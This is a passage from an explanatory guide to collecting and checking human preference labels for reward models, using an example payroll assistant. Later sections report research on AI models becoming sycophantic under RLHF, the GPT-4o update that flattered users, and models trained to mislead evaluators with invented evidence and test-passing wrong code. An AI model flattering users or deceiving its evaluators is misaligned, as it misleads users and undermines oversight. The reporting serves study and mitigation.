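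The payroll team should record the annotator's code, recruitment source, qualifications and pay rate with each label, along with the time spent, which adds little cost. If 20 annotators split 18,000 labels equally, each supplies 900. If the team later learns that one of them used a chatbot, it can find those 900 labels and replace them in 75 hours, for $4,500. Without the codes, it would have to recheck the whole dataset or leave the bad labels in.

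## Measuring whether labels can be trusted

The payroll team has started to receive labels, but most of the pairs have no known correct answer. The team can still check whether annotators agree with each other, whether they make the same choice when they see a pair again, and whether they choose correctly on a few pairs with settled answers. Agreement between annotators is the most common of these measures and the easiest to misinterpret.

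### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of pairs to which two annotators give the same label. If two people label 200 pairs and match on 150, their raw agreement is 75%. Two people choosing at random would also match on many pairs, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement. The chance agreement $p_e$ is how often the two would match if each chose A at their own overall rate, independently of the other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

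| | Each picks A half the time | Each picks A 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose A | 75 | 135 |
| Both chose B | 75 | 15 |
| Disagreed | 50 | 50 |
| Chance agreement | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 |
| Kappa | 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.50 | 0.07 / 0.32 ≈ 0.22 |

The lower figure could arise if response A always came from the stronger model. The annotators would mostly agree that the stronger model won, but much less about which pairs were the exceptions. If the team then randomly swapped the A and B labels in its records, each annotator would have picked A about half the time, and kappa would rise to about 0.50 even though no one's preferences had changed. A published kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the team ordered the responses.

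A lack of variety in the ratings lowers kappa, because kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues report a final kappa of 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.43 for coherence. Part of the difference is probably because nearly all the responses were coherent, so annotators would often have agreed by chance.

Small samples also make kappa imprecise. With 200 pairs and evenly split choices, a kappa of 0.50 has a margin of error of about 0.12. In the payroll team's two pilots of 120 pairs, raw agreement rose from 70% to 82%. If choices were evenly split, kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.63. That increase is about two standard errors, so the new guidelines probably helped, but the team can't say precisely how much.

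For graded labels, researchers often use a weighted kappa that penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. On a scale from 0 to 4, a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as one between 0 and 1. This weighting suits ratings better than preferences. If one annotator marks A as slightly better and another marks B as slightly better, the penalty is small, even though the two labels would train the model in opposite directions. A team that uses weighted kappa for preferences should also report how often annotators preferred the same response.

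### Control items

Agreement doesn't reveal which annotator is wrong, or whether both are. Teams therefore mix control items into the ordinary work.

| Control item | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A pair with a known answer | Guessing, or ignorance of the subject | Differences of taste |
| A pair that the annotator has already judged | Unstable judgement | An error that the annotator repeats |
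| A repeated pair with the responses swapped | A habit of favouring one position | An error that the annotator repeats |
| Two identical responses | Inattention, or a position habit | Ignorance of the subject |

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses a simple model in which an annotator, on each pair, either is fully committed and chooses as ideal judgement would, or picks at random. If the control pairs, whose answers are known, are clear enough that a committed annotator always gets them right, then someone committed on a share $v$ of pairs scores $v + (1-v)/2$ on average. A score of 90% therefore means guessing on 20% of pairs.

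The payroll team could build test pairs using answers that contain a wrong amount according to the reference sheet. These should look like ordinary pairs, because annotators who recognise a test will take more care over it. The team should leave out pairs on which the specialists disagree, since it would be penalising annotators for an opinion.

Identical responses are a simpler test of attention. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. They gave identical pairs the maximum score in 46 of 48 judgements and never went below 4. Annotators also rated some pairs again after a long delay, in reversed order. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and the average change was at most a third of a point. So people who pass an attention check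 can still change their ratings slightly when they judge a pair again.

Small shifts in judgement matter more when people choose between responses, because they can reverse the choice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days to repeat 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response 68% of the time. If their underlying preferences had not changed, this would correspond to a flip rate of about 20% for each choice. Choices marked "slightly better" were much less stable than those marked "much better", so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" choices. The researchers had already discarded 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.

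In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may have favoured whichever response they read last. Showing some pairs in both orders would distinguish these explanations. A preference task can also include pairs of identical responses, where a consistent preference for one side must come from position bias. Randomising the order for each annotator stops this bias from favouring one model, but the bias still adds noise.

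*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, and at least 15 to 20 items per person. Each repeat should come after at least 20 other items, preferably in another session. If each of the payroll team's 20 annotators labels 900 pairs, repeating 5% gives 45 repeats per person. These would take the whole team 75 extra hours and cost $4,500. Even 45 repeats can only identify clear problems, because an annotator who matches 80% of their earlier choices could have a true rate from about 68% to 92%.

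### More pairs or more labels per pair

The earlier formula for random slips implies that labelling new pairs is more useful than relabelling the same ones. The table shows the difference if the payroll team can afford 18,000 labels, each with a 75% chance of being right, and takes a majority vote on any pair with several labels. The last column gives the equivalent number of perfectly labelled pairs, which is the number of pairs multiplied by $(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the error rate after voting.

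| Labels per pair | Pairs | Accuracy after voting | Equivalent clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,000 | 75% | 4,500 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 84% | 2,836 |
| 5 | 3,600 | 90% | 2,264 |

Three annotators on one pair often just confirm each other, while three new pairs provide evidence about three different contrasts.

This calculation leaves out the cost of producing new pairs. If a pair costs as much to produce as $c$ labels, then for the price of one label, single labels give $0.25/(1+c)$ of a clean pair and three labels give $0.473/(3+c)$. The two are equal when $c$ is about 1.25. At $5 a label, repeated labels give more clean pairs per dollar once a prompt and its two responses cost more than about $6. Sampling two responses to a help-desk question costs far less than that, but paying a specialist to spend 15 minutes writing a prompt costs more.

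Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, studied whether to label more images once or fewer images several times when training image classifiers. In their theory, labelling every image once is the best use of a fixed budget if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. In their experiments, single labels were best even at much lower accuracy, including when only about one simulated worker in five was reliable and the rest guessed. Single labels were also best with real crowdsourced data.

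Khetan and colleagues' method trains a model on all the labels, treats its predictions as provisional answers, and estimates each worker's reliability by comparing the worker's labels with those predictions. It then retrains the model using those estimates. When they instead used a standard method that estimates reliability from agreement between workers, results on one dataset improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five. The lesson applies only partly to preference data, because a choice between two friendly messages may not have a correct answer in the way that a picture of a dog has a correct label.

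A team still needs repeated labels to measure agreement between annotators. It also needs them for test pairs, because a perfect reward model would score only 75% against labels that are 75% accurate. Repeated labels also make sense for rare requests when no fresh pairs are available, and for questions on which the team wants to know how opinion is divided. They don't correct an error that annotators share, because the majority label will be wrong too.

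A team can also add labels only where they are needed. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues started with three annotators per sample and added two more when the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. Samples averaged 3.41 annotators each, so about one in five needed the extra two. If the payroll team labels most pairs once, it could send the "slightly better" choices to a second annotator.

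### HelpSteer's combining rule

HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference combine several labels for each pair into one. Each annotator's choice on the six-level scale becomes a score from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and each pair has three to five scores. Wang and colleagues keep the three scores that lie closest together and drop the pair if those three span more than two points. Otherwise, they average the three scores and round to the nearest whole number.

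In their example, the scores are −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the team discards the pair. Scores of −1, −1 and 1 pass the filter, but their average rounds to zero. This means neither response is preferred, and the team leaves the pair out of reward model training.

No pair with five labels can fail this rule. At least three of the five scores will always favour the same response, and any three scores on the same side span at most two points. With scores of −3, −3, 1, 2 and 3, the rule keeps the last three and records that the second response is better, even though two of the five annotators thought it was much worse.

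Wang and colleagues report how the weighted kappa of HelpSteer2-Preference changed along the way.

| Stage | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All labels | 0.489 |
| Closest three labels, without pairs that span more than two points | 0.843 |
| Also without pairs that average zero | 0.878 |

For HelpSteer3-Preference, agreement is 0.890 overall and 0.857 for the multilingual subset. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment and quality control as well as filtering. But all these high figures cover only labels that passed the filter, and filtering out disagreement will raise any measure of agreement.

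Filtering out pairs on which annotators disagree raises kappa even when the labels are guesses. If three annotators picked among the six scores at random, 28% of pairs would pass the filter, and the surviving labels would have a weighted kappa of about 0.83. HelpSteer2-Preference's labels are clearly much better than guesses, because their kappa was 0.489 before filtering and only about 10% of pairs failed. The final kappa alone can't show this. A high kappa also doesn't mean that annotators agreed on the winners, since 22% of pairs still averaged zero at the stage where kappa was 0.843. A team that publishes a filtered kappa should also report the raw kappa and the share of labels and pairs it removed.

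### Three causes of disagreement

Wang and colleagues drop pairs with large disagreements because the task may be too subjective or annotators may have missed something important. These two problems call for different responses. Unclear guidelines may also cause large disagreements.

| Cause | Payroll example | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | One annotator overlooks a wrong deduction | The annotator changes the label on a second look | Correct the label |
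| Unclear guidelines | Annotators disagree about whether a deadline five years away is worth mentioning | Each person is consistent, and they explain the rule differently | Rewrite the rule and relabel |
| Difference of value | One annotator prefers a frank message to an employee with debts, and another a gentle one | Each person is consistent, and they explain the rule the same way | Keep the split on record, or choose a policy |

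Repeated pairs help to separate mistakes from the other two causes. The payroll annotators agreed with each other on 82% of pairs in the second pilot. Suppose that each of them makes the same choice 90% of the time when a pair comes back. If they always had the same underlying preference, they would also match each other 90% of the time. The shortfall implies a stable difference on some share $d$ of pairs:

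$$0.9(1-d) + 0.1d = 0.82$$

This gives $d = 0.10$, so annotators have settled but opposite preferences on about one pair in ten. More attention won't change those labels.

Having annotators label the same items again can't show whether a stable difference between them comes from their values or from the guidelines. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of three annotators, one of whom takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and the third practical. Each can apply their own reading with perfect consistency. To find the cause, the team has to ask annotators to explain a sample of their choices, or compare how different groups answer the same items.

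Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets that had individual labels from several people for each pair: MultiPref, with 10,000 pairs and four annotators per pair, and an unfiltered version of HelpSteer2. After setting aside pairs with only ties and slight preferences, they found opposing preferences in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and recorded possible reasons for the disagreement, allowing more than one per pair.

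| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Errors that an annotator might have missed explain only a minority of these cases. The percentages are rough because the researchers' own classifications agreed with a kappa of just under 0.6. Disagreements about length don't have to reflect different values. A payroll team could settle many of these pairs by telling its annotators that users want short answers. Zhang and colleagues show that most disagreement isn't caused by carelessness, but they leave open how much of it better guidelines could remove.

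### Are the preferences stable?

A more radical criticism is that some labels don't express a preference at all. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. They looked for the same behaviour in two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains ratings of chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains people's ratings of how harmful prompts are.

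In PRISM, one participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated an accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache at 89 and then 15. These examples come from 44 cases that the researchers selected because the ratings differed, so they don't show how common such large differences are. In PluriHarms, one person gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to the same request in different words. Across prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points, while 70.8% were within 15.

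Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent annotators affect the majority judgement. For each PluriHarms annotator, they compared the spread of ratings within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with the spread in random sets of that person's ratings. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority judgement of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If that pattern holds elsewhere, treating inconsistent annotators as random noise would make a model too lenient about harm.

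The headline figure makes the result look clearer than it is. The verdicts came from simulated panels of five annotators, with a harm threshold of 50. Panels of consistent annotators reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, but panels of inconsistent annotators also did so on 11. The stricter ratings aren't necessarily the correct ones, either. The measure of inconsistency is also indirect, because a theme can contain both mild and severe prompts. Someone who carefully separates them may look less consistent than someone who rates the whole theme as harmful.

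Another objection is that statistical models can already give each annotator a separate error rate. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that an absent opinion, a confusing question and a real difference of values need different treatment, and that errors leaning in one direction won't average out. They also argue that inattention doesn't fully explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among people who pass attention checks. But they concede that many comparisons, particularly those with a clear difference in quality, probably do rest on stable preferences. They say it is unknown whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would produce better reward models.

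Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when an experiment presents a response they rejected as the one they chose. Fifty crowd workers each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After some comparisons, they saw one response presented as their choice and had to explain why it was better. Four times per person, it was actually the response they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

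The explanations give a more mixed picture.

| Explanation after a swap | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Identified the swap | 9% |
| Described the response originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped response | 21% |
| Too vague to match to either response | 35.5% |

In about a third of cases, people gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they had kept some memory of it. They clearly defended the response they had rejected in only about a fifth of cases. The experiment shows that people often failed to recognise what they had chosen, but not that their original choices were wrong or that they would have chosen differently a second time.

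Wu acknowledges that the page showed only one response, whereas professional annotation tools often show both, and that professional annotators may behave differently from crowd workers. The pairs were also hard to judge, or at least noisy, since participants agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. People might notice more swaps if one response were plainly better. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a fluent explanation as proof of a careful label, especially since Wu also found that a reward model's accuracy is a poor indicator of corrupted labels. The payroll team should keep both responses on the screen while annotators write their reasons.

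### Keeping disagreement or removing it

Majority voting makes a divided group look more united than it is. Suppose 60% of users prefer a short answer and 40% a detailed one. A reward model trained on every individual label would learn a score difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. If the team first takes a majority vote among three annotators, the short answer wins 65% of the time and the difference grows to 0.61. With five annotators, the difference is 0.77. Training on the larger difference pushes the policy more strongly toward giving everyone the short answer.

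Zhang and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence in practice. They trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined ratings and measured the gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair. The average gap was 1.57 where annotators agreed on a winner and 1.34 where some strongly preferred one response and others the other. Training on every label separately was not enough to fix the problem. A model that predicts a range of scores for each response, instead of a single number, did better, raising the probability of correctly telling a divided pair from an agreed one by 0.16.

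Keeping disagreement is only useful if the dataset has enough labels to reveal it. With three annotators per pair, a quarter of evenly divided questions will get a unanimous label by chance. With ten, only one in 512 will. The responses must also differ in ways that people care about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose between responses written or selected to express different values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within every country.

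Ordinary sampling would have hidden most of that variation. When the researchers gave the same everyday prompts to 21 language models, on average only 15% of sets of four responses contained one that leaned towards traditional values. Annotators who see four secular answers can't reveal a preference for a religious one, so their agreement would be weak evidence of what they want. Asking one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. The team used this approach to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries, in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses.

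In PRISM, 1,500 participants from many countries rated responses to prompts that often concerned contested values. Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it. Participants received no guidelines on what makes a response good, which avoids imposing the researchers' standard but makes it harder to tell whether ratings differ because people hold different values or because they understood the task differently. Some variation in such data has neither cause, as the changing scores for an identical greeting show.

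A dataset for a particular product needs to preserve less annotator disagreement than a study of public opinion does. If two payroll annotators disagree about whether an amount is right, one of them is wrong, and the team should correct the label. If they disagree about how blunt a message to an employee should be, the team can keep every label on those pairs and collect more from the office managers who will send the messages. The team may still choose one house style, but it will know how many of its users would have preferred another.

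## Errors that annotators share

Agreement can't reveal a mistake that most annotators share. Two annotators who judge independently and are each right on 80% of pairs will agree on 68% of them, and so will two who are each wrong on 80%. Annotators are probably right on most payroll questions, but when a wrong amount appears in a neat, confidently worded answer, most of them may be wrong, and the agreement rate would look the same.

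### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Reinforcement learning makes a shared error worse because it moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this with the exact solution of the penalised objective from the first section:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

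Suppose the payroll assistant initially writes long answers 30% of the time and short ones otherwise, and both are equally good. Annotators slightly prefer long answers, picking them in 55% of comparisons. A Bradley-Terry reward model then learns to score long answers higher by $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, about 0.2 points, and training multiplies the odds of a long answer by $(0.55/0.45)^{1/\beta}$.

| Penalty strength β | Odds multiplied by | Long answers after training |
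|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 34% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 96% |

If annotators shared a bias of five percentage points when comparing equally good answers, they would agree with each other on 50.5% of the pairs, almost as often as if they chose at random. The team would need about 400 of these comparisons before the bias reached two standard errors.

Best-of-N uses only the ranking and ignores the size of the gap. If the scores differ only because of length, a long answer wins whenever one is sampled, which happens 76% of the time with four samples and 99.7% with 16. In practice, answers also differ in quality, and training usually stops before it reaches the exact solution, so the drift is slower. The starting model also matters, since a habit that appears in one in 1,000 of its answers would reach only about 5% at $\beta = 0.05$.

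### Length and formatting

Answers can grow longer in real training. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on ArenaHard, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Annotators' tastes may contribute. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that crowd workers rated longer answers higher until the answers became repetitive.

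Some preference for length is justified, since a longer answer can contain more of what the user needs. To isolate the effect of style, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers, adding one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. Three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature, and several reward models and language model judges rated the same pairs. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

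The reward models' training data offers a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 of its pairs, when only one response used list formatting, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, close to the preference in the invented example. Yet in the rewritten pairs, the reward models favoured jargon much more than people did, and contradicted the human majority on it more than half the time. They also strongly favoured lists, but so did people, about as strongly.

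A few biased pairs may be enough to bias a reward model. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favour lists, links, bold text and emojis. When biased pairs made up less than 1% of the training data, the reward model still developed a significant format bias. Best-of-N and DPO then exploited that bias, because changing the format is easier than improving the content. In the payroll dataset, 1% would be 60 pairs.

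The bias can also reverse. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a test with school mathematics answers whose length could change without affecting correctness. An older reward model favoured wordy answers, while some newer ones penalised them. A team therefore has to measure the bias in its own data. If specialists set aside 400 pairs in which they consider both responses equally good, annotators with no length bias should choose the longer response about half the time.

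### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes by instructing models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowd workers marked factual errors without seeing those instructions, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves. The table excludes refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Answers in which crowd workers reported a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
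|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in answers that sounded authoritative. The workers had instructions to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. In an earlier part of the study, annotators' agreement about factual errors was 0.64 on a scale that corrects for chance, which the researchers considered good. But annotators can also agree this closely when they miss the same errors.

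First impressions also seemed to affect more detailed judgements. When crowd workers saw an answer written for a different prompt, they marked it as less factual as well as less relevant, although its facts had not changed. Asking annotators about accuracy separately therefore doesn't guarantee that they judge it independently.

The researchers checked only 300 examples for each type of error, and they acknowledge that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, but this may be because good answers sound more assertive. The researchers also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning, was more assertive than other models at the same quality rating. This is weak evidence about the effect of training because the models differed in other ways.

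The payroll team can look for this bias by having specialists recheck a sample against the reference sheet. If annotators miss many more wrong amounts in confident answers than in cautious ones, tone is affecting the labels.

### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether a response matched the user's beliefs, then fitted a statistical model to predict which response people chose. The model was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of being chosen, although no single feature changed a response's probability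 of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

In another experiment, crowd workers compared pairs of answers to users who had stated one of 266 misconceptions. One answer persuasively endorsed the misconception, while the other corrected it and explained why it was wrong. People usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time on the hardest ones. When the correction came without an explanation, the reward model scored the endorsement higher 95% of the time across all misconceptions. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each endorsement from 4,096 samples.

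Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic before that stage. Best-of-N sampling with the same reward model reduced two forms.

Shapira and colleagues help explain such mixed results. They took prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and for each they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

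Their theory also shows that a reward model can favour correction even if annotators prefer agreement in most pairs, because under Bradley-Terry the preference depends on the average of the log-odds. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs and 5% of the time in a tenth. The log-odds for the nine pairs add up to about +1.8 and those for the tenth are about −2.9, so the average is negative and the reward model favours correction. Clear, consistent labels against harmful agreement can therefore outweigh many slight preferences for it.

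The largest recent study of human labels finds a weaker bias than the early work might suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how strongly responses validated users' claims in HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. In the table, each gap is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more validating, minus the share in which it was less validating.

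| Dataset | Preferred response more validating | Less validating | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In the remaining pairs, both responses were equally validating. Much of the preference for validation came from cases where the user was right, such as valid factual claims, where the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that this weakens the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter. The differences between datasets may come from who the annotators were, what examples they saw and what they had to judge.

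A weak preference can matter once training amplifies it. The more validating response won 59% of non-tied comparisons in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The researchers also point out that a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general from cases where agreement was correct. The payroll team should therefore separate prompts where the user is right from prompts where the user is mistaken, and check how often the agreeing response wins in each group.

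### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. It also believes that user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

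Adding a useful signal can cause the combined reward to favor flattery even if the signal's weight is modest. Suppose the main reward takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer and the signal from user ratings adds 0.5. If user ratings make up a share $w$ of the total, flattery changes the combined reward by $-0.3(1-w) + 0.5w$ points. Flattery therefore lowers the reward at a share of 30% but raises it at 40%.

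OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem for different reasons:

- Offline evaluations, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Sycophancy was not an explicit part of their testing, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

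OpenAI chose to launch because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test had the same weakness as the new reward, since both measured whether people liked the answers. It therefore could not detect answers that people liked but that were bad for them.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give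 heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

The account doesn't establish how much of the change came from user ratings. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no results from training the same update without the ratings. The explanation is plausible, though. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased.

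For the payroll assistant, the team could use user ratings to find problems but have annotators judge the amounts using a reference sheet.

### Persuasive wrong answers

A policy can also learn to make its mistakes harder to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models either to answer a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argue for the answer, or to write a program. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgements.

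| Task and source of the reward | Increase in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely increased. After training, the reading models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model's wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the starting model's attempt passed 58.3%.

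For the programming task, Wen and colleagues based the reward on tests instead of human labels. They rewarded programs that passed the two easiest official tests, because evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. A verifiable reward can therefore have the same weakness if it checks too little. When they trained with an accurate reward instead, the models became more correct and misled people far less often. The experiments used small models and strict time limits, so they don't show how large the effect is for current models or for experts with more time.

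These results complicate the advice to collect fresh pairs after each round of training. The new responses contain the policy's current mistakes, but annotators may be worse at spotting them. The payroll team should therefore build new control items from each version of the assistant. If annotators prefer the new version but accept more wrong amounts, the assistant has become more convincing but not more accurate.

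### More time, better tools and different judges

More checking should help evaluators catch errors that are visible on careful inspection, but these studies give little direct evidence of how much. In the programming experiment, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and still made more mistakes, but that difference is too small to show what a much longer limit would do. The reading experiment gives more reason to doubt that extra time is enough. One reward model was trained on judgments people made without a time limit, yet the policy trained against it still misled evaluators who had three minutes.

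Being able to look up facts is not enough either, since Hosking and colleagues had told their crowd workers to do so. A reference sheet with the correct amount gives annotators a more specific task, but it can't cover every claim. AI tools that help annotators find mistakes have their own biases, which the next section covers.

Having one person write the prompt and another judge the answers might reduce sycophancy, because the judge has no stake in the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this would help, but they did not test it. The crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment were not the people who held the misconceptions, and they still sometimes preferred answers that endorsed them. A separate judge may also share the user's mistake.

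Separating the roles is easy for payroll questions from the help desk, since the managers who asked them don't label the answers. It is much harder in long conversations. Lambert notes that the conversation has to continue in real time, so it isn't practical to wait for someone else to judge each turn.

### Balancing the pairs

A team can balance its pairs so that style predicts the label less well. Suppose the longer response won 3,600 of the 6,000 payroll comparisons. The team could keep the 2,400 pairs in which the shorter response won and a random 2,400 of the others. Length would no longer predict the winner, but the team would discard a fifth of its data. If longer answers were in fact better more often, the balanced data would also train the reward model to penalize length. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) combines balanced sampling with a length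 penalty in the reward model's loss.

Another method is to add pairs in which the rejected response has an unwanted style. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had a particular feature and rewrote the rejected one to add it. After further training on such pairs, reward models contradicted the human majority in 32.5% of cases overall, down from 39.4%. Their RewardBench scores barely changed.

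The results behind this average varied widely. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The original reward models had not favoured lists or sycophancy more than people did, so the extra pairs pushed them too far against both. A reward model that matched people's preferences would also keep any bias that people share.

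### Correcting the reward

A statistical correction subtracts the estimated effect of a feature, such as length, from the reward. In the invented example, subtracting 0.2 from the reward of every long answer returns their share to 30%. This correction is right only if none of the annotators' preference for long answers was justified. If long answers deserved to win 52.5% of comparisons instead of 55%, the best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ would write them 54% of the time. The team can't determine from the labels alone which part of the preference to remove.

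Once one feature is corrected, training can also exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with and without a length penalty, four times at each of three settings.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
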